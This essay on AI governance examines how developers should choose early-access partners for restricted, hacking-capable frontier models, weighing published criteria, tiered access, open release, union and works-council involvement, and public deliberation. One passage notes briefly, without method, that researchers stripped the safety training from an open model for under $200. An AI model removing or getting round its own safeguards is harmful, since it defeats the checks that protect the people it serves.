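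Khan's most important objection concerns measurement. OpenAI wanted the centre to develop some of its tests with the companies whose models it would examine. Khan accepted that the centre needs the companies' expertise, but argued that it should publish its methods and keep the final say over them. Otherwise a neutral law would rest on standards the industry had shaped. The same could happen with access criteria. If existing partners helped define a "qualified defender", the definition might well describe organisations like themselves, even if the rule was public and applied to everyone.

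### Access tiers tied to capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* offers a more detailed plan for deciding which models need restricted access, with three tiers. Anyone could use models meant for learning, even anonymously. More capable models for research and business would require registration and identity checks, which would get stricter as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and developers would not release these for download.

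A regulator would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, how independently it can act, how serious its area of use is, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the model would go in the highest one. For example, a developer could not get a model with strong hacking abilities into the lowest tier by selling it as a maths tutor.

Under the plan, an independent body would preferably assign models to tiers. Developers could do this faster, but nobody would verify their decisions. Legal thresholds carry authority but are imprecise and slow to change. The independent body would publish the criteria for each tier, the evidence it asks for and the conditions of access, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards.

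This would reduce the number of models that need an access list, and would stop developers from restricting harmless models to make them seem exclusive. It would help less with choosing organisations, because access to the top tier would still depend partly on somebody's judgement of "legitimate need".

### Do neutral criteria favour large organisations?

A rule that applies to everyone can still regularly exclude the same kinds of applicant. Anthropic's easiest tier requires organisations to replace certain access keys every seven days. A bank's security team could arrange this in an afternoon, but a rural hospital with one overworked technician might never manage it. None of the companies has published refusal rates by type of organisation, so it is unclear how often this happens.

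A supporter of published rules could separate requirements that protect the model from those that merely make an applicant look competent. There is good reason to require applicants to replace their keys, because this limits the damage if someone steals one. A professional certificate is only one sign of skill, so the rules could accept a record of successful repairs instead. They could also let a security provider apply on behalf of several hospitals.

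A hospital that could not keep the model secure would still not qualify, and probably shouldn't, since a thief could use its access to attack other hospitals. Public comment would help somewhat, because hospital associations could object to a needless requirement before it took effect. But organisations with few staff also have the least time to write comments, while large companies can pay lawyers to write them.

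### More qualified applicants than places

A developer can admit everyone who qualifies only if it has room for them. Limited capacity is a serious problem in the first few weeks of a release, when a developer may be able to supervise only a handful of partners. It matters less later, as the size of Google's and OpenAI's application schemes suggests.

When there are more qualified applicants than places, the rules need a way to rank them or choose among them at random. Any ranking involves a judgement about what matters most, even when the rules are published. But publishing rules in advance can ensure that whoever makes that judgement does so before knowing exactly who will apply, and lets others criticise it.

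Appeals are also less useful when time is short. An organisation that was denied access to Mythos Preview in April and won its appeal three months later would have won after the general release of Fable 5. A useful appeal would have to take days, or the developer would have to keep a place or two free for applicants who won.

### Can applicants game published criteria?

Applicants could also exploit published criteria, though differently from the adversaries The Next Web described. If a rule requires a business registration at least a year old, a criminal can buy an old company. If a rule rewards published security research, an applicant can pay someone else to write it.

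A patient attacker can get around secret criteria by sending in several applications and learning from the results. It is better to publish what an applicant must prove and keep some of the methods of checking it confidential. Banks, for example, know many of the rules they must follow, and examiners still inspect their books. The developer can also watch how a partner uses the model and, if the partner lied, withdraw access and explain why.

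Honest applicants may also focus on whatever the rules measure. A company might collect certificates and neglect its defences. Changing the criteria regularly would limit this, but frequent changes make the rules harder to follow and give insiders more chances to influence them.

### Making models available to everyone

Supporters of open models would let anyone download them, so nobody would have to decide who gets early access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* opposes this for frontier models but describes the benefits fairly. People can run an open model on their own computers without sharing private data, adapt it to neglected languages, examine it independently, and depend less on a few companies. The paper lists Nvidia and Hugging Face among the companies that favour openness. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open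 models, though it recommended preparing to act if their capabilities grew.

The main objection to releasing a model openly is that nobody can take it back. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's older open models, with less than $200 of computing. Releasing a model openly on its first day would also deny defenders a head start. For a model unusually good at hacking, the risks of open release seem to outweigh the benefits, at least for the first few months.

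The argument for openness gets stronger once attackers can download an equally capable model. Published rules could therefore end restrictions when an independent tester finds such a model, unless somebody publicly justifies extending them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set such an end point, and the executive order does not include one.

### The five applicants under published rules

Suppose the published rules admit any organisation whose systems many others depend on, that can keep the model secure, and that agrees to use it only for defence.

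The bank would qualify easily, and so would the software non-profit if the rules accepted its record of repairs in place of certificates. The hospital group would probably fail because it lacks the staff to supervise the model. It would get a letter explaining this and could reapply with a security provider.

The outsourcing firm would qualify if it agreed not to use the model on claims, and the developer could not reject it merely for being unpopular. Its claims handlers could have commented on the draft rule about permitted uses, but they might not have known then that their employer would apply.

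The utility would also qualify, unless the rules excluded foreign organisations. If they did, officials would have to defend that exclusion in public, which they did not do when they restored Mythos 5 only to American institutions in June.

That leaves four qualified applicants for three places, and the result depends on how the rules choose among them:

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | The bank and the outsourcing firm have staff ready to apply on the first day; the non-profit and the utility compete for the last place |
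| Lottery | Each has a 75% chance, so there is a one in four chance that the non-profit misses out |
| Highest bid | The bank, the outsourcing firm and the utility; the non-profit cannot compete |
| Number of outsiders each repair protects | The non-profit first, then probably the bank and the utility |

The last method fits the purpose of the head start best, but it requires estimates that applicants will dispute. A lottery is harder to manipulate but wastes some of the benefit. Whoever writes the rules could guess who is likely to apply and pick the method that favours the applicant they prefer, so the choice of method needs public comment as much as the entry requirements do.

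## The case for giving workers a say

Commenting on draft rules would give the claims handlers in the invented example only an indirect say. There is a case for involving them, or representatives they elect, much more directly. An employer that gets a powerful model early can reorganise work around it before its competitors do, and its employees bear part of the burden. Employees also know how systems fail in practice. On this view, their representatives should help set the criteria for early access, or at least the conditions attached to it.

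This argument combines points that unions and labour economists make about AI and automation at work. No union appears to have made the whole argument about early access.

### Costs and knowledge

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker explain in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) that economists typically assume a firm automates whenever this is profitable, ignoring what displaced workers lose. Suppose the outsourcing firm would gain $1 million by replacing its claims handlers, who would lose $1.5 million in pay before they found similar jobs. The firm would go ahead, although it and the handlers together would be $500,000 worse off. Insurers' customers might gain from cheaper claims handling, so the handlers' loss doesn't prove that the change is a bad idea. But the handlers' representatives would make sure that whoever chose the early users knew about that loss.

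Some AI developers expect large job losses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment up to 20%, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026).

A narrower argument rests on workers' knowledge. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that working people know what they need day to day better than a distant engineer or senior executive does. This is plausible for some kinds of knowledge. A claims handler may know that one insurer's forms often carry the wrong accident date, and that experienced staff phone to check. A developer's tests would probably miss this, and a model that relied on the form would reject valid claims. But the handler has no special insight into whether hackers are more likely to target a bank or a power utility. Workers'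 knowledge is therefore a better reason to consult them about how an employer uses a model than about which employers get it.

### Repairing software and reorganising work

The case for giving workers a say is weak when a partner uses a model only to find and repair software flaws. Few jobs are at stake, and employees benefit from the repairs, since an attack could expose their personal records or stop their pay. A hospital may need nurses to tell it which machines can't be switched off for an update, but it can ask them after it has the model.

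General commercial use is different, because the employer's advantage may come directly from changing people's jobs. Such changes take time, though, and the two-week head start with GPT-5.6 was hardly long enough to reorganise a department. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology, is a better example, because an approved American drug company had about five months to change how its laboratories worked before a European rival could apply. If developers permanently kept their best models off general sale, the choice of users would matter much more to workers than it has so far.

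It is also hard to predict which workers would lose. Findeisen and colleagues note that plants adopting robots typically hire more staff, often at the expense of competing firms. If early access to AI works the same way, some of the people it harms will work for companies that never got the model. The outsourcing firm's staff might even want their employer to have early access, for fear that a rival would otherwise take its contracts.

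### What unions have asked for

The AFL-CIO published its principles in October 2025, six months before Project Glasswing. The federation represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, according to its announcement of the principles. Three of its eight priorities are relevant here:

- **Bargaining.** Employers and unions should negotiate over the adoption of new technology, and workers should get advance notice if it will eliminate jobs.
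- **Research and development.** Workers and unions should take part in AI research that the government pays for.
- **Public purchasing.** A government agency should not adopt an AI tool that affects work or services without negotiating with its workforce and their unions at an early stage.

The principles don't mention early-access partners, which is unsurprising given their date, but the purchasing principle could still apply to some of these partners. Government agencies were reportedly among the institutions that regained Mythos 5 in June. If an agency wanted to use such a model to process benefit claims, the AFL-CIO would expect it to negotiate first.

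In May 2026, a month after Glasswing began, the AFL-CIO released a poll on its principles. AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that more than nine in ten respondents supported most of the protections tested. Only 7% of employed respondents said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them, while 94% thought workers should know. The results for "worker voice" were less striking, at somewhere above 72%. The federation was polling on its own programme, so the wording may have increased support. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* noted that unions were the most trusted source of information on AI but were not trusted by a majority. The findings that the federation highlighted concern AI at work, not who should get a new model first.

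European federations have asked for similar rights, usually through legislation. *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, a resolution of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), would oblige employers to involve unions in workplace decisions about AI and give workers' representatives the information they need for meaningful consultation. A list of ETUC's demands published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, also includes measures to prevent market concentration. This demand is more relevant to early access, which can strengthen companies that are already dominant. ETUC's general secretary, Esther Lynch, said that the rollout of AI was too important to leave solely to chief executives, according to the confederation's *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe’s jobs*.

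In Britain, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) drafted a bill in 2024 that would make employers consult unions before using AI for high-risk decisions about staff. Its Welsh branch, TUC Cymru, made a similar demand in November 2026 after a workshop with 20 union representatives (Shipton, *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*, 2026).

Australian unions want AI models regulated as well as the workplace. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (2026), Melissa Donnelly, who leads the country's main union federation, called for a public body to license AI models, which could ultimately ban unsafe ones from the Australian market. She also complained that President Trump had become a de facto regulator of new models who considered only American interests. The body she proposed would decide which models Australians could use, but not which Australian organisations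 could use them first.

A brief search in early December 2026 found no union that had asked for or been given a role in choosing early-access partners, though unions may have raised the matter privately. The closest public statement came from the Alphabet Workers Union (2026), which represents some employees of Google's parent company. In February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards, the union's elected board declared that "our employers should not be in the business of war". The union opposed supplying one kind of customer, but it did not ask to help choose the others.

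Unions may have focused on the workplace because that is where they have members and legal rights. The secrecy of the lists probably contributed, since a union that doesn't know its members' employer has early access has no reason to ask about it. Giving unions a seat on the body that picks partners would go well beyond what they have requested, but requiring employers to consult staff before using a model would be close to it.

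### Agreements and contracts

In December 2023, the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership, the best-known agreement between American unions and an AI company. Microsoft agreed to teach union leaders and workers about developments in AI, consider their views when developing it, and work with them on public policy. It also agreed on terms that would make it easier for its workers to join a union. In the vocabulary used earlier, the partnership combines informing workers with consulting them.

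The partnership gave the AFL-CIO a channel to a company that later used and sold Mythos Preview, but there is no public sign that the two discussed the model.

Unions have made more agreements with AI companies since then, mostly about training and construction. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers in AI, and a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. These agreements give unions regular contact with the developers, but nothing in Mills Rodrigo's account suggests that they give unions a say over releases.

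Contracts with employers can be more specific. Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won up to six months' notice of new technology in 2018. Hollywood writers' 2023 contract requires studios to tell writers when material the studios give them was generated by AI, and to discuss their use of AI with the union at least twice a year if it asks. Other unions have negotiated limits on surveillance and protection against job losses from AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026). But employers often resist. Public-sector unions in Ontario brought AI terms into contract talks this year, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) described an arbitration ruling as evidence of that resistance.

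Notice periods may also be too long for early access. Six months' notice is nearly three times the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. An employer that had to wait six months before changing anyone's job would lose its lead entirely. Some unions might welcome that, but it would be unreasonable to impose the same wait on a company repairing its software.

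Governments can also consult unions directly. Canada's new advisory council on AI and labour includes representatives of 12 unions. At the council's first meeting, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026) asked that employers give notice and consult unions before introducing AI. The council only advises, but it shows that a government can include unions in national AI policy without much difficulty. The US executive order on early access gave unions no comparable role.

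### Works councils and the EU's AI Act

German employees have much stronger rights. In a workplace with at least five permanent employees, they can elect a works council, which has legal rights to be informed, consulted and sometimes asked for consent. Coverage is uneven because employees have to initiate the council themselves. Findeisen and colleagues report that 41% of German workers had a works council in 2015. The share ranged from 9% in workplaces with up to 50 employees to 89% in those with more than 500.

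A works council's power depends on what the technology does. If it introduces a new way of organising work, the employer must inform the council and discuss the plan with it. If a system can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, the employer needs the council's agreement, and if they can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The CHRO Association, which represents personnel chiefs, warned employers in *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) that employee representatives "hold a veto, not just a voice" over such systems.

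Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an outside expert whenever it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. Without the expert, the council would have to rely on what the employer and the model's developer chose to explain. The employer's payment is like the money that let residents in Philadelphia hire their own planners.

The CHRO Association advises companies to negotiate about categories of AI use instead of named products, because products change quickly. This would suit early access well, because a works council could settle terms in January for any tool that drafts decisions on insurance claims, and the employer could then start using a new model in June without negotiating again. Law firms also recommend starting early. In *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), Covington tells companies in Germany to work out early whether they must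 involve the council.

The EU's AI Act gives workers a weaker right. Before an employer uses a high-risk AI system at work, it must inform workers' representatives and the employees who will be subject to the system, but it doesn't have to ask for anyone's view. High-risk systems include many of those used to hire people, allocate tasks or monitor performance. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027.

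The duty also has a gap that matters for early access. If a model takes over the claims handlers' work without assessing or supervising them, they might well not count as "subject to" the system that replaced them. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament asked the Commission for a further law on AI and management, but that request also concentrates on systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them.

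None of these rights lets employees decide which employers get a model. The rights begin to matter when an employer plans to use one.

### Does worker voice block investment?

A common objection to giving workers a say is that they will demand higher pay or protect old jobs, so owners will invest less. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that expects its staff to take part of the return on a new machine may not buy it.

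In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) studied the effect of worker board seats using a change in German law. Until August 1994, every German stock corporation had to give workers at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. After that, new corporations with fewer than about 500 employees were exempt, but existing ones had to keep their worker seats. They compared corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the seats.

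The 2020 revision gives these estimates for firms with worker seats, compared with firms without them. The figures for assets are converted from logarithms.

| Outcome | Estimated difference | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | Close to zero; the simpler comparisons rule out more than 4% |
| Output per worker | About 2% to 8% higher | Very uncertain; a fall is also possible |
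| Fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and patents | About 54% to 73% higher | Very uncertain; no difference is also possible |
| Fixed assets per worker | About 56% to 80% higher | Statistically significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the comparison |

These results are good evidence against the claim that worker seats deprive a company of capital, but weaker evidence that the seats increase investment, because the estimates vary widely. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarises an earlier version of the study, gave the better-known figure of 40 to 50 percent more capital. It also reported that firms with worker seats produced more of their output in-house, but this effect was closer to zero in the revision's smaller sample. More capital isn't always good for a company, since managers and workers may prefer expansion to paying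 dividends, and the study had no data on dividends.

The near-zero effect on wages may weaken the case for board seats. It could mean that the worker directors had little power, or that they used their power for other things, such as keeping the firm stable. IZA, a labour economics institute, pointed out that shareholders kept the majority and so could always outvote them. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if workers had a veto.

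Findeisen and colleagues studied works councils, which have more direct power over jobs. They used a survey of about 15,000 German workplaces to find those that installed industrial robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers there with similar workers at plants without robots, and compared the robots' effect in plants with and without works councils.

Works councils raised the chance that a worker stayed with the plant by about 4 percentage points, mainly where replacement workers were plentiful. Where replacements were scarce, employers had good reasons to keep their staff anyway. Workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, because the councils prevented pay cuts.

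The plants with works councils were just as likely to adopt robots as those without, and had as many robots per worker. While plants were introducing robots, the share of staff in training was 14.5 percentage points higher in those with councils than in similar plants without them, compared with about 5 points higher before. Productivity was about 30% higher afterwards, compared with roughly 12% higher before. These comparisons rest on around 200 plants. They are also only descriptive, so the differences may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have works councils.

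Plants with councils hired fewer new people around the time they adopted robots, which hurt job seekers, although total employment grew about as much as elsewhere. Only current staff elect the representatives, so the representatives naturally put current staff first.

The evidence on digital technology is less favourable. In German data from 2016, workplaces with a works council had somewhat less digital equipment on average, though councils seemed to encourage it where many jobs were physically demanding. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that the results for robots hold for software.

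There is little evidence on AI itself. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that European workers took up generative AI faster in workplaces that involved staff closely in decisions. The data come from a single point in time, and involving staff isn't the same as giving them a representative with legal rights. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption*, which describes a new project on German works councils, calls the subject largely unstudied. In heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute, which surveys German workplaces about AI, accepted that consulting a works council may sometimes slow a rollout, but thought the time worthwhile.

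Together, these studies make it unlikely that worker participation would generally stop companies from investing in AI. They don't show whether it would cause a delay of a few weeks, which would matter far more for early access than for a robot that a factory will use for ten years.

### Whom unions represent

About a tenth of American employees belong to a union, and only about 6% do in private companies. A union representative who helped choose early users would therefore speak mostly for people who had never voted for a union. This is a serious objection to giving unions a general mandate, but it is less serious if the alternative is that nobody speaks for employees, as seems to be the case now.

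Workers without a union can also be consulted. British employers planning large redundancies must arrange an election of employee representatives if there is no union to consult, and a developer could ask applicants for early access to do the same. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) examines boards that set standards for a whole industry. Such a board might be better able to notice harm to people at rival firms, whom an applicant's own staff have little reason to protect. But representatives need time and money to do their work well. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues that workers' organisations need resources to take part where the important decisions are made.

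Unions are also divided over AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that construction unions want the work of building data centres, while the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want limits on driverless vehicles. It quotes a labour researcher as saying, "There is no single voice for labor." Electricians and plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to oppose bans on building data centres. An official of an electricians' union argued for data centres in the New York Times in August, and the president of an office workers' union replied in the Guardian that unions should unite against them.

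Unions' disagreement about data centres would matter most if one person had to represent all workers. If that person came from a construction union whose members build OpenAI's data centres, claims handlers might reasonably doubt that the representative would put claims handlers' interests first. Still, these unions could probably agree that an employer should tell its staff before it replaces them with a model.

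### Three ways to involve workers

**A seat on the selecting body.** A workers' representative could join whatever group at the developer or in government chooses the partners. Of the three designs, only this one would let workers influence both the criteria and the choice of partners. However, a single representative could easily end up like the hand-picked residents on the anti-poverty boards Arnstein described. The German results come from boards where workers held a third of the seats, and even there the effect on wages was close to zero. Developers also haven't described any committee for a representative to join. A seat would be most useful while the criteria were being written, because workers could contribute what they know about jobs without having to compare two utilities' defences. Unions have sought a hearing in public licensing before, over nuclear reactors.

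Under a consultation duty, an organisation applying for early access would tell its employees' representatives how it planned to use the model, and attach their written response to its application. The developer would have to read the response but could still approve the application. The duty should apply only if the organisation wanted to use the model for more than security, and the deadline should be short, perhaps ten working days. This resembles what unions have requested, and it would give the developer information it doesn't otherwise get. However, an employer might consult only the staff it expected to agree, and the duty wouldn't cover employees of rival firms.

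The developer could attach conditions to early access, such as forbidding partners to use the model to replace staff during that period, or requiring them to give notice and offer retraining first. Such a condition would also help people at rival firms, because a partner couldn't use its head start to lower its costs and undercut those firms. But it would end with the early-access period, and it might delay changes that benefit customers. The main difficulty is enforcement. The developer may be able to tell from its records that a partner is using the model on insurance claims, but not why someone lost a job. Employees would need to know about the condition and be able to complain to somebody other than their employer. The developer would also be reluctant to cut off a paying customer.

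| Design | Decisions it affects | Who could stop a harmful use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on the selecting body | Criteria and names | The body's majority | One person can't represent all workers and is easy to outvote |
| Consultation by applicants | Information about planned uses | The developer, if it reads the response and objects | The employer controls the process |
| Conditions on access | Permitted uses and removal | The developer, after a complaint | Depends on the developer's willingness to enforce |

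Conditions on early access seem the best starting point. They directly address the harm workers have most reason to fear, and the first partner can begin before anyone decides who speaks for all workers. A duty to consult employees would make the conditions work better, because employees who have seen their employer's plan can tell when the employer breaks its promises. If the selecting body becomes permanent, it is worth adding a seat for a worker representative, provided the representative has access to the applications and money for expert advice.

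### What would change for the five applicants

The bank wants the model for its security engineers, so it could start at once. Before using it in customer service, it would have to consult the affected staff. A finance union might welcome being consulted. Aegis the Union's British campaign, *AI Starts with Workers*, calls for the people who will use AI to have a voice in how employers introduce it, and does not oppose AI itself.

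A duty to consult workers would add almost nothing at the software non-profit, which has few paid staff. Many of the people who repair free software are volunteers, and no union or works council represents them. The non-profit would still have a strong claim to early access.

The hospital group's staff could improve its application by identifying the systems that doctors and nurses can't do without for even an hour, but hospital managers don't always ask them. In October, the head of an Irish public-service union said that none of the 30 organisations that had contributed to the health service's AI strategy represented workers (The Irish Times, *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit*, 2026). Even with its staff's help, the group would probably need a security provider.

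The utility's employees may already have more power than any of these designs would give them. If the utility is in Germany and would use the model to search staff logins for signs of an intruder, the works council might have to approve the system, because it could also reveal how people work. An American union representative on the selecting body would be of little use to these employees and might prefer to give the early-access place to an American company.

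Worker participation would make the most difference at the outsourcing firm. Its application would have to mention the plan to replace the claims handlers, and the developer could then limit the firm to security work while the model remained restricted. The firm might withdraw if security was only a minor reason for applying. If it accepted the limit, the handlers would keep their jobs at least until the general release and would have some warning of what their employer intended to do afterwards.

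## The case for giving the public a say

Most people with a stake in an access decision don't work for any of the applicants. A hospital group's patients and a utility's customers, for example, have no union to speak for them. People who want the public to have a say usually appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some part in making it.

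### Who counts as affected

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The principle offers a possible solution to a puzzle about democracy. The people are supposed to rule, but they can't decide by vote who "the people" are, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that, under the all-affected principle, nearly every person on earth should ideally have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. Lagerspetz (2015) explains and then criticises his argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. It starts from the fact that the outcome of a decision often determines whom it affects. Suppose a developer must give its last place to either the hospital group or the utility. If only those whose situation changes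 may take part, the patients are entitled to a say if the hospital group wins, and the utility's customers if the utility wins, so nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over. Goodin therefore included everyone whom a decision could possibly affect, which he took to be nearly everyone because almost any resource could go to some other use. He accepted that this was impractical and wanted institutions that came as close to it as possible.

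The case for giving the public a say is more direct for access lists. Mythos Preview found flaws in software that nearly everyone uses, so the choice of who gets to fix them first matters to almost everyone with a phone.

Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of identifying who should decide. Read this way, the principle doesn't identify a second-best group either. If the whole world can't vote on an access list, it doesn't follow that American voters should, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

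Including too many people can also harm those with the most at stake. For example, a million people with no stake in a decision might be allowed to vote on it alongside the 1,000 claims handlers it affects. Goodin's answer was that the million would vote more or less at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices and mistaken ideas about their interests. Even if the million did vote at random, they would rarely split exactly evenly, and 1,000 handlers who all voted the same way would still lose about one time in six.

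In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that living near one another was once a rough guide to who affected whom, but no longer is. This supports including the foreign utility's customers. But he also notes that the principle covers only who should vote on matters that ought to be settled by a vote. Someone could accept all of this and still think that the choice between a bank and a hospital shouldn't be made by a vote.

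Dahl and Goodin were writing about governments, but Fung and Gray report that most contributors to their book extend the principle to companies and other organisations. They also describe kinds of influence weaker than a vote, such as a right to speak, or a duty on decision-makers to examine the effects on other people. The most modest use of the principle is as a "tripwire", meaning that somebody should investigate if a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. Decisions about who gets early access could easily meet both conditions. Lagerspetz similarly accepts that people whom a decision significantly affects usually have a right to be heard, which might mean a right to information, consultation, complaint or reconsideration. That is much less than a worldwide vote, and it is probably the most that the principle alone can justify.

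### Weighting votes by stake

The usual fix is to give more say to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a simple version in which votes are weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects each voter. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes count equally, but pass if votes are weighted, so each person gets their way on the proposal that matters most to them.

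Weighting votes on an access list is harder. Suppose the bank and the hospital group are competing for the last place. The bank has 30 million customers, each with a stake of 0.1, and the hospital group has 200,000 patients, each with a stake of 10. The bank wins by 3 million to 2 million. If each customer's stake is really 0.05, the bank's total falls to 1.5 million and the hospital group wins. Nobody could measure these stakes accurately enough to say which figure is right, so whoever set the weights would in effect choose the partner. Lagerspetz argues more generally that weighting works only if people already agree on which interests count, how large they are and how to balance them, and politics is largely a dispute about those things.

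Weighting also has an unattractive history. Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave people between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Supporters of such systems argued in part that people with more property had more at stake, and the bank's shareholders could make the same argument today. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake does not always mean having a strong interest, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still get more influence than some poor people.

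Angell and Huseby also discuss two rival schemes. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions, so a claims handler could spend most of it on the outsourcing firm's application. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would adjust people's votes according to how well off they are, which would probably help patients who had no other protection against an attack. Angell and Huseby reject both schemes, but all three views imply that a body choosing early-access partners should hear directly from patients and claims handlers, since a sample of the general public might include neither.

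### Legitimacy and an independent body

The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, applied this kind of reasoning to restricted models in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. It described a "double legitimacy crisis", which is procedural because people affected by decisions about AI have little influence over them, and structural because a few companies control the technology with limited oversight. IHRB cited the release of frontier systems to select commercial organisations as a cause of growing concern. It wanted companies to treat the people affected as rights holders, including those who don't know that an AI system affects them.

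IHRB's most concrete proposal is for data centre developers to sign agreements with local communities, with enforceable promises about jobs, infrastructure or the environment. This approach is harder to apply to early access to AI models, because a town can refuse to cooperate with a developer, while the scattered users of a web browser have nothing to withhold. For frontier models, IHRB proposed shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before release, independent audits and oversight that goes beyond voluntary self-regulation. It didn't propose a body to choose the early-access partners.

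Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, which could bring together private and public organisations, "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. The company didn't mention members of the public or control over access, and it still controls admission through its own verification programme.

The essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, published on the Free Systems newsletter, takes the idea much further, proposing to turn Glasswing into an industry-wide body with its own board, money and decision-making. It would assess models quickly against standards known in advance. Without such independence, according to the essay, Glasswing could become a cartel whose members withhold licences from competitors.

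The essay also explains how to make a voluntary promise binding without a new law. If an American company publicly commits to a code and then breaks it, the Federal Trade Commission can treat this as deception. Online advertisers already have a code that works this way, and the body that runs it has taken more than 120 compliance actions. A developer could similarly promise to admit partners only under criteria that an outside body has approved. However, the essay proposes industry self-regulation with no seats for the public, so a board independent of Anthropic could still consist entirely of people from other technology companies.

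Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, is more sceptical of new bodies. If a cooperative shared out access to closed models, the people who ran it and wrote its rules would still be gatekeepers, so lobbying would shift to them. Lovén also argues that access to frontier models increasingly affects how well people can take part in politics. If so, the first organisations to get access to a model might use it to write better submissions on who should get the next one.

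### What the public has been asked

Several companies and at least one government have asked large numbers of people about AI or related technology. The figures below for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI on its 2023 project.

| Organiser and year | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
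| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model's behaviour |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of collecting public views on the use of AI |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and data storage |
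| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 residents | Scam advertisements |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for |
| Microsoft AI, 2026 | Anyone, for six weeks | A draft code of conduct for its models |

Anthropic's 2023 project had the clearest effect. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles the participants had supplied, and it was less biased than the standard version in some areas. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that, according to Landemore, a small internal team wrote with help from the model and a few outside experts. OpenAI's project funded prototypes, but Landemore writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could have supported.

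OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project also surveyed about 1,000 Americans. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, concluded from the survey that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users. That view concerns governance as well as behaviour, though it doesn't address who should get access to a model.

Taiwan's exercise was the most deliberative of those in the table. Tang explains that the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements, many of them made with AI. They then chose 447 people who matched the population statistically and seated them at tables of ten. Participants had to persuade the other nine people at their table before their idea could go further. By contrast, Anthropic's 81,000 users each spoke to an AI interviewer and did not have to respond to one another.

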